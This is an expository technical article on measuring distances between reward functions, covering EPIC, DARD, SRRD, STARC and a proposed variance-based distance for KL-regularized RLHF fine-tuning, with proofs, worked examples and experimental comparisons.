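In Reacher, EPIC places Pref closer to the true reward than Regress, although the policy trained on Pref received well under half as much reward. DARD correctly places Regress closer. The EPIC distances have standard errors of 3.9 for Pref and 10.8 for Regress over five runs, so the difference of 17 could easily be due to chance, and EPIC's result is better described as a failure to distinguish a good reward model from a bad one. The DARD distances have standard errors of about 2, so their difference of 14 is less likely to be due to chance.

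The two Regress rows are the best evidence for Wulfe and colleagues' explanation. In Bouncing Balls, the policies trained on these rewards did equally well, but the EPIC distance is 690 for the network trained on real transitions and 14.4 for the one trained on shuffled pairs. Training the network on the impossible transitions EPIC uses removes nearly all the distance.

The size of a DARD distance is harder to interpret. In Reacher, the ordinary network's distance is 19 higher than the shuffled network's, but their returns don't clearly differ. Pref's distance is only 14 higher than the ordinary network's, yet its return is far lower.

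Some of the experimental design favoured DARD. In Bouncing Balls, Wulfe and colleagues gave the learned rewards the squared distance between a state and the next state as one of their inputs, because it makes a network unreliable on impossible transitions. They also trained the learned rewards on the shaped reward rather than the true one, because otherwise there would have been little shaping to remove. (Reacher has so much shaping that the plain Pearson distance is about 0.37 for all five alternatives to the true reward, so it cannot distinguish them.) They also changed Reacher by adding a reward for reaching the goal and lengthening the time between states from 2 simulation steps to 5.

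They made that last change because DARD works badly where neighbouring transitions have nearly the same reward. DARD compares each reward with those of nearby transitions. If the true rewards of two neighbours are −5.00 and −5.01, and the learned reward has errors of around 0.05, the difference between the two learned rewards is mostly error. EPIC compares each reward with those of transitions from all over the environment, so the same errors are small relative to the differences it measures.

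PointMaze, the maze from the EPIC experiments, has this problem because the agent moves only a little at each step. Under the random policy, a Regress model had a DARD distance of 0.195 from the true reward and an EPIC distance of 0.015. Under an expert policy, the DARD distance rose to 0.48. When Wulfe and colleagues made each step five times as long, the DARD distance under the random policy fell to 0.016. EPIC also had an advantage in this maze. The true reward doesn't depend on the next state, so the learned models tended to ignore the next state, and impossible next states did little harm.

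DARD also depends on its transition model. Replacing the simulator with a learned model usually made little difference, but in Reacher, with expert transitions, it lowered the Regress model's distance from 0.184 to 0.143. Small errors in the predicted states changed the rewards enough to make the reward models look more alike than they were.

### Comparing rewards from incomplete data

EPIC and DARD both assume that one can evaluate a reward on any transition. When only a table of observed transitions and their rewards is available, for example from records of past behaviour, EPIC does not remove all of the shaping. Nyanhongo and colleagues trace this partly to the usual estimate of the averages, which divides by the number of sampled states and actions even when the table lacks most of the corresponding transitions.

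The illustration has eight states, a true reward of 1 for every transition, and random potentials with magnitudes up to 20. The canonical reward should always be 0. Over 1,000 simulations, its standard deviation was 0 with complete data, 2.84 with a third of the transitions missing, and 7.36 with 77% missing.

Their alternative is the Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD), which adds four averages to the canonical form:

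C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S₁) − R(s, A, S₂) − γR(S₃, A, S₄) + γ²R(S₁, A, S₅) − γR(S₂, A, S₆) + γR(S₃, A, S₆) − γ²R(S₄, A, S₅)]

S₁ and S₂ are the states that follow s′ and s. S₃ is the starting states of all observed transitions, and S₄ is the states that follow them, so the formula uses the whole sample, not just the neighbourhood that DARD uses. These first averages leave some shaping behind, and the other four cancel it. S₅ and S₆ are the states that follow S₁ and S₂. Every average except the last two is over transitions that the agent could take. The last two pair states that need not follow each other, but the observed data will usually contain some of these transitions, because S₂ is part of S₃ and S₁ is part of S₄.

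Nyanhongo and colleagues prove upper limits on how much shaping remains in the canonical reward, relative to that reward's possible size. If M is the largest potential and Z the largest unshaped reward, the limits are M/(3Z) for SRRD, 2M/(3Z) for DARD and M/Z for EPIC. SRRD's limit is lower partly because their definition divides the remaining shaping by Z times the number of terms in the formula, which is eight for SRRD and four for the others. Without this division, the limit is 8M/3 for both SRRD and DARD, and 4M for EPIC.

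The experiments are more convincing. In a 20-by-20 grid and a grid version of Bouncing Balls, Nyanhongo and colleagues sampled transitions from a reward and from a shaped copy of it, so the correct distance was always zero. SRRD needed fewer transitions than DARD to approach zero, and DARD generally needed fewer than EPIC. When the agent could only move to neighbouring cells, the data always included less than 10% of the conceivable transitions, and EPIC did hardly better than comparing the raw rewards. But a measure that always returned zero would have passed this test perfectly, so the results need to be read alongside a test of whether the measure can tell different rewards apart.

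The second test was to identify which agent a reward came from, using the most similar rewards with known agents. It covered seven domains, including the video games StarCraft II and Montezuma's Revenge and a set of hospital records, with four kinds of reward in each. SRRD was significantly more accurate than EPIC in 22 of the 28 combinations and than DARD in 24. Averaged over all 28, accuracy was about 67% with raw rewards, 70% with EPIC or DARD, and 74% with SRRD. SRRD's lead was generally larger for hand-written rewards, to which the researchers had added shaping in several domains, than for rewards inferred from behaviour. Recognizing agents is also a different task from predicting how well a policy trained on a reward will perform.

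### What else one can ignore in a known environment

SRRD and DARD still ignore only shaping, scale and constant shifts. Skalse and colleagues argue that someone who knows the environment should ignore more differences between rewards. In the earlier example, where a robot moves between a hall and a kitchen, the kitchen door might jam half the time. One reward is 4 if the robot tries the door and gets through, and 0 if it tries and fails. Another is 2 whenever the robot tries the door, whether or not it gets through. Both are 0 otherwise. Trying the door gives an average reward of 2 in both cases, so every policy has the same expected return under the two rewards. But the EPIC distance between them is about 0.50, if the discount is ½ and all states and actions are equally likely.

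Skalse and colleagues call this kind of change S′-redistribution. It moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the action's average reward. It also covers any change to the reward of an impossible transition, because an outcome with probability zero does not affect the average. In a deterministic environment such as text generation, where each action has one possible outcome, S′-redistribution can only change the rewards of impossible transitions.

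Two of the researchers had already proved that two rewards rank all policies in the same order in a given environment if and only if they differ by potential shaping, positive scaling and S′-redistribution. STARC is designed to give a distance of zero in exactly these cases. This standard is stricter than having the same optimal policy, because STARC gives a positive distance to two rewards that share a best policy but rank two mediocre ones differently.

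STARC is a family of distances, all computed in three steps:

1. Canonicalize. Replace each reward R by a standard form c(R), which must be a linear function of R, must differ from R only by shaping and S′-redistribution, and must be the same for all rewards that differ only in these ways.
2. Normalize. Divide c(R) by its size, so that scale no longer matters. Any norm will do as the measure of size, such as the sum of the absolute values (L1) or the square root of the sum of the squares (L2). A canonical reward of zero everywhere stays as it is.
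3. Measure. Take the distance between the two results, again with any norm.

Skalse and colleagues show that EPIC nearly has this form, since it equals half the weighted L2 distance between two normalized canonical rewards. The main difference is that EPIC's first step removes shaping but not S′-redistribution.

The canonical form that they recommend for practical use is Value-Adjusted Levelling (VAL):

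c(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)]

Here S′ is the random state that action a leads to from s, and V(s) is the expected return from s under some fixed policy, such as one that acts at random. VAL measures the action's advantage, which is how much better the action is than what the fixed policy does on average. Averaging over S′ removes S′-redistribution. Shaping lowers V(s) by Φ(s), so the shaping terms cancel as they do in EPIC's canonical form.

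Suppose the door works, the discount is ½, and the fixed policy stays or goes with equal probability. The robot gets 4 for going from the hall to the kitchen and nothing otherwise. The value is then 3 in the hall and 1 in the kitchen, so going to the kitchen has a canonical reward of 4 − 3 + ½ × 1 = 1.5. With a potential of 10 in the kitchen, the reward for going there becomes 9 and the kitchen's value becomes −9, so the canonical reward is still 9 − 3 + ½ × (−9) = 1.5. These values are the same as in EPIC's canonical form because a random policy in this environment makes every transition between rooms equally often, but they would differ with the jammed door.

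Another canonical form, the "minimal" one, is the smallest reward equivalent to R. For L2 norms it always exists and is unique, and it leads to tighter guarantees. But Skalse and colleagues found that it required too much computation even for their small experiments.

### Guarantees in both directions

STARC distances are meant to be small exactly when it is safe to use one reward in place of another. Let J_A(π) be the expected return of policy π under reward A, and let range(A) be the difference between the highest and lowest expected returns that policies can get under A. If training on reward B changes a policy from π to π′ without lowering its return under B, so that J_B(π′) ≥ J_B(π), the loss under A is J_A(π) − J_A(π′). Skalse and colleagues measure this loss as a fraction of range(A).

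They call a distance d sound if there is a constant U such that for all rewards A and B, and all such changes from π to π′,

J_A(π) − J_A(π′) ≤ U × range(A) × d(A, B)

So a small distance guarantees that training on B cannot do much damage by A's standards. They call d complete if there is a positive constant L such that for all A and B, there is at least one such change with

J_A(π) − J_A(π′) ≥ L × range(A) × d(A, B)

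Completeness means that a large distance between A and B guarantees that training on B could do serious damage. Without it, the distance could be large between two rewards that are practically interchangeable, and someone might reject a good reward model as a result. Completeness also requires the distance to be zero if all policies are equally good under A and all policies are equally good under B.

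Soundness is more general than Gleave and colleagues' regret bound for EPIC, which compares only optimal policies. Training seldom reaches an optimal policy, and fine-tuning with a KL penalty isn't meant to. Soundness covers any change of policy that does not lower the return under B, however small the improvement or far from the optimum. This generality also makes it pessimistic, because it must hold for the worst such change, and a training run may make a much better one.

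All STARC distances are sound and complete in environments with finitely many states and actions and a discount factor γ below 1. The soundness proof resembles the proof of EPIC's regret bound. If two normalized rewards differ by at most δ on every transition, switching to a policy that is no worse under one lowers the expected discounted return under the other by at most 2δ/(1 − γ). The rest of the proof converts this bound to the original units and to the norms the distance uses, and each conversion introduces a constant.

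From these two properties it follows that any two sound and complete distances are the same up to constant factors. Let W be the worst possible loss for A and B, as a fraction of range(A). If d₁ is complete, L₁ × d₁ ≤ W. If d₂ is sound, W ≤ U₂ × d₂. Putting these together gives

d₁ ≤ (U₂ / L₁) × d₂

and swapping the roles of d₁ and d₂ gives a limit in the other direction. Mathematicians call such distances bilipschitz equivalent. Skalse and colleagues conclude that one should not expect to improve on STARC in any substantial way.

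This claim is too strong for practical purposes. The constants depend on the environment, and the theorems don't rule out a U₂/L₁ of 1,000. Even a factor of 2 can change a ranking. If d₁ puts two reward models at 0.10 and 0.15 from the true reward, d₂ could put them at 0.20 and 0.10. The theorem determines which rewards should be at distance zero and how the distance should shrink as rewards approach each other, but it doesn't help to choose between two members of the family.

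### Why the angle matters

The geometry behind these results is simpler than the proofs. Each policy has a vector that records how often it makes each transition, with later transitions discounted. Skalse and colleagues call this vector the policy's occupancy measure. The policy's expected return is the dot product of its occupancy measure and the reward vector, which means multiplying how often the policy makes each transition by that transition's reward and adding up the results.

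Each policy is therefore a point, and each reward is a direction in which returns increase. The points for all policies form a solid with flat faces. With 32 states and 4 actions, the space of rewards has 32 × 4 × 32 = 4,096 dimensions, but the solid has only 32 × 3 = 96. Shaping and S′-redistribution change a reward only in the other 4,000 dimensions, at right angles to the solid, where they cannot affect the order of any two policies. Scaling changes only the reward's length. Once we remove these differences, two rewards can differ only in the angle between their directions.

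Suppose that, on a flat field, A increases towards the north and B towards the north-east. Walking 100 metres south-east keeps B constant but loses about 71 metres in A's direction. If the angle between A and B is one degree instead of 45, a walk of the same length that keeps B constant loses less than 2 metres. The completeness proof shows that such a walk exists inside the solid of policies, and the soundness proof shows that no walk can lose much more. Every STARC distance is equivalent to this angle up to constant factors.

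### How EPIC can have a regret bound and still be unsound

EPIC measures the angle in a space that still includes S′-redistribution directions, which do not matter in the given environment. Skalse and colleagues use this to prove that EPIC is unsound in every environment. They take a reward A and its exact opposite, B, shrink both, and add the same large, irrelevant reward to each.

For example, suppose the canonical form of A has a part of size 0.01 that affects what policies earn, and an unrelated part of size 1 that is purely S′-redistribution. B has the same canonical form, except that the small part's sign is flipped. The correlation between them is 0.9998, so the EPIC distance is 0.01. But the optimal policy for B is the worst possible policy for A, so using it loses 100% of the gap in return between A's best and worst policies. Shrinking the small part further brings the EPIC distance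 as close to zero as we like without reducing this percentage.

This does not contradict EPIC's regret bound. In fact, Skalse and colleagues extend that bound from optimal policies to any change that does not lower the return under B:

J_A(π) − J_A(π′) ≤ U × ‖A‖₂ × D_EPIC(A, B)

Here ‖A‖₂, the overall size of reward A, replaces range(A). In the example, ‖A‖₂ is about 1, while the difference between the best and worst policies is only on the order of 0.01. An agent that follows the worst policy therefore satisfies the bound, because its loss is small compared with ‖A‖₂, even though it loses everything it could have gained by choosing a better policy.

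Skalse and colleagues argue that a loss should be compared with the range, because its absolute size means little unless we know how much there was to lose. This seems correct for a fixed environment. If no policy can teleport, a huge reward for teleporting should not make other mistakes look minor. The argument is less clear for someone who wants a reward that will work in many environments, because the large part that A and B share might matter a great deal in another environment. Skalse and colleagues also mention distances that, like EPIC, do not depend on the environment, but these have only the weaker guarantee.

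EPIC is not complete either. In the counterexample, two rewards are zero except when the agent takes action 1 in state 1. Reward A is then 1 if the agent stays in state 1 and a small amount ε if it moves to state 2. Reward B swaps these two values. Both rewards therefore rank policies by how often they take action 1 in state 1, whatever the transition probabilities. Yet with two states and two actions, all equally likely, a discount of ½ and ε = 0.1, the EPIC distance between A and B is about 0.74, slightly more than for two unrelated rewards.

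A and B are equivalent only because every other transition has zero reward. If the agent could also get a reward of 0.5 elsewhere, the optimal actions under A and B might differ. Their equivalence is consistent with the theorem of Ng and colleagues that only shaping is harmless in every environment, because that theorem is about additions that stay harmless whatever reward they are added to.

### The case against DARD

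The paper that introduced DARD gives no regret bound, and Skalse and colleagues doubt that DARD's transformation is a sound basis for one. EPIC's canonical form is always a shaped version of the original reward plus a constant, but DARD's need not be, because its last term depends on s and s′ together, while shaping is the difference between a function of s′ and a function of s. The transformed reward may therefore rank policies differently from the original. Applying the transformation a second time can also change the result, which should not happen if the first application produced a standard form.

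They also prove that DARD is not complete. In their example, an agent cycles through three states in a fixed order, whatever actions it takes. Both rewards are zero on these transitions, but on impossible transitions one reward gives 1 for action 1 and the other gives 1 for action 2. Every policy therefore gets zero return under both rewards, but the DARD distance between them is positive.

The example works only because Skalse and colleagues define DARD with a coverage distribution that includes impossible transitions. Wulfe and colleagues took their transitions from policies acting in the environment. If we do the same here, every reward in DARD's formula is zero, including the one in the last term, because each state leads to only one next state. Both transformed rewards are then zero everywhere, so there is no difference to measure.

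The criticism still holds in environments where actions matter. On the line where an agent can move one unit at a time, a reward for jumping from 0 to 3 has no effect on any policy but enters DARD's last term and can change the distance. It is unclear how much this matters in practice, since the Feasibility reward, which was pure noise on impossible transitions, had a DARD distance of 0.00 in both environments that Wulfe and colleagues tried.

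### How well STARC predicts regret

Skalse and colleagues compared 223 distance measures, including STARC, EPIC and DARD, in small random environments with 32 states, 4 actions and a discount of 0.95. They generated 192 environments and 16 pairs of random rewards in each. Two random rewards nearly always have almost nothing in common, so they moved from the first reward in each pair to the second in 16 steps to include some rewards that were close together. For each of the resulting 49,152 comparisons, they computed the regret of using each reward's optimal policy under the other reward, as a fraction of the range, and averaged the two regrets.

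The table shows how well some of the distances correlate with regret. "Weighted" means each transition counts in proportion to its probability, so impossible transitions don't count. "VALPotential" subtracts and adds the same values as VAL but doesn't average over next states, so it removes shaping but not S′-redistribution.

| Canonical form | L2 for size and distance | Weighted L2 for both | L1 for size, weighted L1 for distance |
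|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.618 | 0.615 | 0.515 |
| EPIC | 0.778 | 0.823 | 0.819 |
| DARD | 0.782 | 0.831 | 0.861 |
| VALPotential | 0.782 | 0.845 | 0.876 |
| VAL | 0.856 | 0.856 | 0.873 |

The first column contains the standard versions of EPIC and DARD, and VAL is clearly better than both. With L1 norms for both size and distance, VAL also reaches 0.873. EPIC accounts for about 61% of the variation in regret, and the L1 version of VAL accounts for about 76%. VAL beat EPIC's canonical form in 40 of 42 combinations of norms.

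Much of VAL's lead over EPIC comes from ignoring impossible transitions. In these environments, an action can usually lead to only about 5 of the 32 states, so most of the entries in each reward are random numbers that have no effect on any policy. Weighting the norms removes these entries and reduces the lead from 0.078 to 0.033. The best result, 0.876, comes from VALPotential, which is not a STARC distance. Skalse and colleagues suggest that weighting may have much the same effect as removing S′-redistribution.

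VAL is more robust to a bad choice of norm than EPIC's canonical form. When the rewards are normalized, VAL's correlation with regret never falls below 0.707, while EPIC's canonical form drops to 0.052 with one combination of norms. But VAL's spread from 0.707 to 0.873 is large for distances that are equivalent in theory, and it shows how much the constant factors matter. The test included no learned rewards. It also used only optimal policies, so it did not check the more general kind of regret that STARC's theorems cover.

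### Estimating STARC in larger environments

For environments too large to enumerate, Skalse and colleagues propose training a network to estimate V for a fixed policy, then estimating the averages and norms from sampled transitions. They tried this in Reacher, using VAL and L2 norms. With L2 norms, the distance between two normalized rewards is 0 if they are equivalent, √2 (about 1.41) if they are unrelated, and 2 if they are opposites.

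| Reward compared with the true one | Expected relationship | Estimated distance |
|---|---|---|
| True reward with random shaping | Equivalent | 0.897 |
| True reward plus a second, lesser target | Similar | 1.257 |
| Random reward | Unrelated | 1.378 |
| Negative of the true reward | Opposite | 1.706 |

The estimated distances are in the right order, but the first should be 0. Skalse and colleagues say the estimates are too large, probably because they sum absolute differences, so errors accumulate instead of cancelling out. That explains the first row but not the last, where the estimate is below the true value of 2. Independent errors in the two canonical rewards would explain both, because they make any pair look less related than it is and so move the distance towards 1.41.

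Skalse and colleagues do not consider the errors a problem for ranking rewards. That is reasonable for four rewards as different as these, but doubtful for learned reward models, which may all be fairly good. If a perfect copy of the true reward has an estimated distance of 0.9, a model with a true distance of 0.1 will probably have about the same estimate, and the estimates will not show which is better.

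Nyanhongo and colleagues also object to the amount of computation. Estimating V means evaluating a policy, an iterative process that can take about as much computation as learning one. Comparing rewards directly was meant to avoid that. Skalse and colleagues had already noted that any fixed policy will do, including a random one, so there is no need to find a good one. This makes the task easier than training, but it still requires many sampled runs and a network that fits them well, and the estimate of 0.9 suggests that the fit has to be very good.

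## Comparing rewards by the policies that KL-regularized fine-tuning gives

STARC uses knowledge of the environment to determine which differences between rewards matter, and knowledge of the training objective can serve the same purpose. The distance between two reward models should be zero if they lead to the same tuned model, because it then makes no difference which one a developer uses, and positive if they lead to different ones.

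This comparison follows the principle of Skalse and colleagues that whether two rewards count as the same depends on what they are used for. If the goal is to find an optimal policy, only the best response matters, so scores of 3, 2 and 0 for three responses are equivalent to scores of 3, 0 and 2. If the goal is to rank every possible policy by return, which is the standard behind STARC, those two sets of scores are not equivalent, but 3, 2 and 0 are equivalent to 30, 20 and 0. Fine-tuning with a KL penalty produces a particular set of probabilities rather than a single best response or a ranking of policies, so it needs its own standard.

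### The tuned policy

Take a single prompt x. The KL-regularized objective is the average, over the policy's own responses, of r(x, y) − β ln[π(y | x) / ρ(y | x)], where ρ is the reference model. Since r(x, y) equals β ln exp(r(x, y)/β), everything fits under one logarithm:

objective = β × E_π[ ln( ρ(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / π(y | x) ) ]

The numerator is not a probability distribution, because its values for all the responses don't generally add up to 1. Call their sum Z(x) and divide by it:

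π_r(y | x) = ρ(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The numerator is therefore Z(x) times π_r(y | x), and the objective becomes

objective = β ln Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π_r)

The first term does not depend on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only between identical distributions, so π_r is the unique best policy. This tuned policy multiplies the reference probability of each response by exp(r/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1.

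Suppose the reference model gives each of two responses a probability of 50%, and β is 1. If a reward model scores them 1 and 0, their unnormalized weights are 0.5e and 0.5, so the tuned policy gives the first response a probability of 73.1%. If the scores are 5 and 0, that probability is 99.3%.

The formula is older than RLHF. Rafailov and colleagues credit it to earlier work and use it as the starting point for Direct Preference Optimization. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (2023) proves a similar uniqueness result for a token-level objective. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) derives the second form of the objective, in which maximizing regularized reward means minimizing the KL divergence from π_r. It interprets this as Bayesian inference with the reference model as the prior.

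No one can compute Z(x) for a real language model by adding up all possible responses. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that training algorithms such as PPO (proximal policy optimization) approximate the optimum by repeatedly sampling and updating. Comparing tuned policies therefore means comparing what ideal training would give. This helps if one wants to judge the reward models separately from the optimizer, but actual training may give different policies.

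### When two rewards have the same tuned policy

For a fixed β and reference model, two rewards r₁ and r₂ give the same tuned policy if and only if their difference depends only on the prompt, across all responses the reference model can produce.

If r₁(x, y) = r₂(x, y) + f(x), the shift multiplies both the weight of every response to x and Z(x) by exp(f(x)/β), so the probabilities stay the same.

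For the other direction, take the logarithm of the formula for the tuned policy and solve for the reward:

r(x, y) = β ln[π_r(y | x) / ρ(y | x)] + β ln Z(x)

If both rewards have the same tuned policy, the first term on the right is the same for both. Subtracting one equation from the other leaves

r₁(x, y) − r₂(x, y) = β ln Z₁(x) − β ln Z₂(x)

which depends only on the prompt. The argument requires ρ(y | x) to be greater than zero, since otherwise the tuned policy gives the response zero probability whatever its score. Language models usually give every token some probability, so in principle the condition excludes nothing, though *From Approximation to Emergence* points out that the probability of a whole sequence can be astronomically small.

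Rafailov and colleagues prove the easy direction as a lemma about their equivalence classes of rewards, and the other direction follows from their formula for recovering a reward from its policy. They also show how to pick one member of each class by subtracting β ln Z(x) from the reward. In the terms used for EPIC and STARC, this is a canonical form, except that STARC requires it to be linear and it is not.

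An earlier and more general result comes from inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer an agent's reward from its behaviour. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, consider an agent that gets a bonus of λ times the entropy of its policy, a measure of how evenly it spreads its choices. They show that a policy π̄ is optimal for exactly the rewards

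R(s, a) = λ ln π̄(a | s) + v(s) − γE[v(S′)]

where v is any function of states. Two such rewards can differ only in v, and changing v is potential shaping. If a response is a single action that ends the episode, the term with S′ is constant and can be set to zero, which leaves λ ln π̄(y | x) + v(x), with v as the prompt-only shift. To get from an entropy bonus to a KL penalty, one only has to add β ln ρ(y | x) to the reward.

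Cao and colleagues also explain the result by counting. With k possible responses, a reward consists of k numbers for each prompt, but the policy has only k − 1 independent probabilities, because they must add up to 1. The one number that the policy doesn't determine is the shift, so it does determine the scale. They remark that earlier researchers who could recover rewards only up to scale had used no entropy term.

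Skalse and colleagues extend this to rewards that depend on the next state. They prove that the entropy-regularized policy determines the reward up to potential shaping and S′-redistribution. Positive scaling can therefore change this policy, although it doesn't change which policies are optimal.

Reward models learn from Bradley-Terry comparisons, which also leave only a shift that depends on the prompt undetermined. So if labellers follow the Bradley-Terry formula and there is enough data, the comparisons determine exactly the part of the reward that fine-tuning uses. A distance that also ignores scale discards information that is in the data and affects the tuned model. This is perhaps the strongest argument for matching the distance to the fine-tuning objective.

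The same argument works for penalties other than the KL divergence. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) analyses a family of penalties that replace the logarithm with other functions. If the tuned policy gives every response some probability, setting the derivative of the objective to zero gives r(x, y) = β f′(π/ρ) plus a term that depends only on the prompt, where f′ is a fixed function for each penalty. If two rewards give the same policy, subtracting their equations again shows that they differ only by a term that depends on the prompt.

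The argument does require a fixed β. Some training procedures partly cancel differences in scale, for instance by adjusting β to keep the KL divergence near a target. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) describes this adjustment as common.

### What it costs to train on the wrong reward

The second form of the objective also gives the regret. Let π₁ and π₂ be the tuned policies for r₁ and r₂. Under r₁, the best possible value of the objective is β ln Z₁(x), and π₂ achieves β ln Z₁(x) − β KL(π₂ ‖ π₁). Averaging the difference over prompts gives

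regularized regret = β × E_x[KL(π₂ ‖ π₁)]

This is an equality, unlike the bounds for EPIC and STARC. In the example with two responses, suppose that r₁ gives scores of 1 and 0, and r₂ gives 5 and 0. The policy tuned on r₂ has an expected score of 0.993 under r₁ and a KL penalty of 0.653, which leaves 0.340. The policy tuned on r₁ has an expected score of 0.731 and a penalty of 0.111, which leaves 0.620. The regret is therefore 0.28, and so is KL(π₂ ‖ π₁). (The unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms is the nat.)

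The regret isn't symmetric. If r₂ is the true reward and someone trains on r₁, the regret is KL(π₁ ‖ π₂), or about 0.77. The unlikely response causes most of the difference. The policy tuned on r₁ gives it a probability of 26.9%, while tuning on r₂ would reduce it to 0.7%, and the KL divergence heavily penalizes giving that much probability to a response that is rare under π₂.

For small differences between rewards, the regret takes a simpler form. Let d = r₂ − r₁, and imagine changing r₁ into r₂ gradually through the rewards r₁ + td, with t going from 0 to 1. For each t there is a tuned policy π_t, and its regret under r₁ is

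β KL(π_t ‖ π₁) = t × E_t[d] − β ln Z_t + β ln Z₁

where E_t is the average over responses from π_t. As t increases, E_t[d] grows at the rate Var_t[d]/β, and β ln Z_t grows at the rate E_t[d]. The regret therefore grows at the rate t × Var_t[d]/β. If the two rewards differ little compared with β, the variance hardly changes along the way, and adding up t from 0 to 1 gives a factor of ½:

regularized regret ≈ E_x[Var(r₁ − r₂)] / 2β

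Each variance is over responses to the same prompt, so a prompt-only shift doesn't affect it.

Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, prove a lemma of this kind, with the variance taken under the tuned policy for some reward between r₁ and r₂. Their equation as printed omits the factor that comes from t, which is less than 1, so it is better read as an upper bound. They use the lemma to calculate how much data reward learning needs. Regret scales roughly with the square of the reward error, and the error is typically inversely proportional to the square root of the number of samples, so ten times as much data reduces regret roughly tenfold. Earlier analyses bounded regret by the error itself, which implied that the same improvement would take a hundred times as much data.

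*Reward Generalization in RLHF* (2024) had proved that the tuned model's probabilities approach the ideal ones as the reward model approaches the human reward, but it did not give the rate of convergence, which the variance formula does.

### A distance without normalization

The approximation suggests measuring the distance between reward models as

D(r₁, r₂) = √( E_x[ Var(r₁(x, y) − r₂(x, y)) ] )

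where y comes from a fixed distribution over responses to x, such as the reference model. To compute it, sample several responses to each prompt, score them with both models, and take the variance of the score differences within each prompt. Then average these variances and take the square root.

D is a pseudometric. It is the root-mean-square difference between the two rewards' scores after within-prompt centring, which subtracts each reward's average score for a prompt from its scores on that prompt, so D satisfies the triangle inequality. If the responses come from the reference model, D is zero exactly when the two rewards differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt, for the prompts and responses that can occur. By the theorem above, this is when their tuned policies are the same.

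D has the same units as the scores because, unlike EPIC and STARC, it doesn't divide each reward by its size. Whether a distance is large therefore depends on β. A distance of 0.1 is small if β is 1 and large if β is 0.01.

There seems to be no published proposal to compare reward models in this way, so D is best regarded as a consequence of the results above rather than an established method. Zhao and colleagues come closest. They define a coverage coefficient, which compares the largest difference between two rewards on any response with the average within-prompt variance of their difference under the reference model. Before finding the largest difference, they allow a prompt-only shift. If C is the coefficient, the exact version of the variance formula implies that

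regularized regret ≤ C² × D² / 2β

C plays a similar role to K in EPIC's regret bound. It is large when the two rewards differ greatly on responses that the reference model rarely produces.

D can therefore be low even when two reward models seriously disagree. Suppose β is 1, r₁ scores every response 0, and r₂ differs only in scoring one response 20, which the reference model produces one time in a million. Then D is only 0.02. But fine-tuning on r₂ multiplies the weight of that response by e²⁰, about 485 million, and raises its probability to 99.8%. The regret under r₁ is nearly 14 points.

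D can also be large when the tuned policies are nearly the same. With two equally likely responses, scores of 20 and 0 are at a distance of 10 from scores of 40 and 0, yet both tuned policies choose the first response more than 99.99999% of the time. STARC's completeness rules this out for its own kind of regret, but D has no such guarantee for regularized regret.

Comparing the tuned policies directly would avoid both problems. Total variation, for example, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to the same set of responses. It is a true metric, but estimating it requires samples from the tuned policies, or samples from the reference model weighted by exp(r/β). In the one-in-a-million example, a thousand reference samples would almost certainly miss the only response that matters. D is easier to estimate because it doesn't involve these extreme weights,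 but for the same reason it can miss such a response.

### Two pairs that the distances order differently

The pair with scores (1, 0) and (5, 0) shows what happens when a distance ignores scale. In a contrasting pair, with scores (0.01, 0) and (0, 0.01), the two rewards score opposite responses higher, but only by 0.01. The reference model again gives each response probability 0.5, and β is 1.

| | (1, 0) and (5, 0) | (0.01, 0) and (0, 0.01) |
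|---|---|---|
| EPIC distance (maximum 1) | 0 | 1 |
| STARC distance, L2 norms (maximum 2) | 0 | 2 |
| Tuned probability of the first response | 73.1% and 99.3% | 50.25% and 49.75% |
| Regularized regret, judged by the first reward | 0.28 | 0.00005 |
| Regularized regret, judged by the second reward | 0.77 | 0.00005 |
| Unnormalized distance D | 2 | 0.01 |

EPIC and STARC give the first pair the minimum distance and the second the maximum, but the tuned policies differ far more in the first pair. D orders the pairs correctly. As an estimate of regret, D²/2β is correct for the second pair, at 0.00005, but for the first pair it is 2, well above either true value. The approximation assumes that the variance stays about the same, but the variance falls as the policy comes to favour one response.

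Skalse and colleagues use the same two patterns to argue against unnormalized distances. Under such a distance, multiplying a reward by a large constant moves it far from the original without changing the order of any policies. Shrinking a reward and its opposite brings them close, although they still rank all policies in opposite orders. Both observations are correct, but with a KL penalty and a fixed β, the large constant changes the tuned policy, while the two tiny opposite rewards both leave it close to the reference model.

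Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, generalize the second pattern. They prove that under any continuous rule for turning rewards into policies, such as entropy-regularized optimization, rewards that are almost as far apart as possible by their version of STARC can lead to policies that are arbitrarily similar. This is a problem for inferring people's preferences from their behaviour, which is Skalse and Abate's aim, because a slight error in the observed behaviour could make them infer nearly opposite preferences. It also means that fine-tuning on two rewards separated by a large STARC distance may produce policies with no noticeable difference.

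### Why STARC's theorems still hold

STARC's soundness and completeness theorems concern expected reward without a KL penalty. They also compare policies that need not be the tuned ones.

Suppose the true reward is (5, 0) and a developer trains on (1, 0). The tuned policy gives the first response with probability 73.1%, instead of the 99.3% that training on the true reward would produce. This lowers the expected true reward by 1.31 points, or 26% of the difference between the best and worst policies. The STARC distance between the two rewards is 0, but this loss is consistent with soundness, which covers only changes of policy that don't lower the expected score under the training reward. Going from 99.3% to 73.1% does lower that score, from 0.993 to 0.731. The policy at 73.1% is best for (1, 0) only after subtracting the KL penalty.

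For the second pair, completeness implies that some change of policy is acceptable under (0, 0.01) but causes a large loss under (0.01, 0), relative to the most that could be lost. Switching from always giving the first response to always giving the second is such a change, because it loses all of the 0.01 points available under (0.01, 0). Fine-tuning with β = 1 never makes this change. The two tuned policies differ by half a percentage point in the probability of each response, which lowers the reward under (0.01, 0) by 0.5% of those 0.01 points.

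The remaining disagreement is whether the measure of success should include the penalty. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) defines regret both with and without it, and says that in many practical settings people care only about the cost without regularization. By that standard, a developer whose true reward is (1, 0) should prefer a policy tuned on (5, 0) to one tuned on (1, 0), because its expected true reward is higher. The regret of 0.28 arises only because the extra 0.26 points of reward come with an extra penalty of 0.54.

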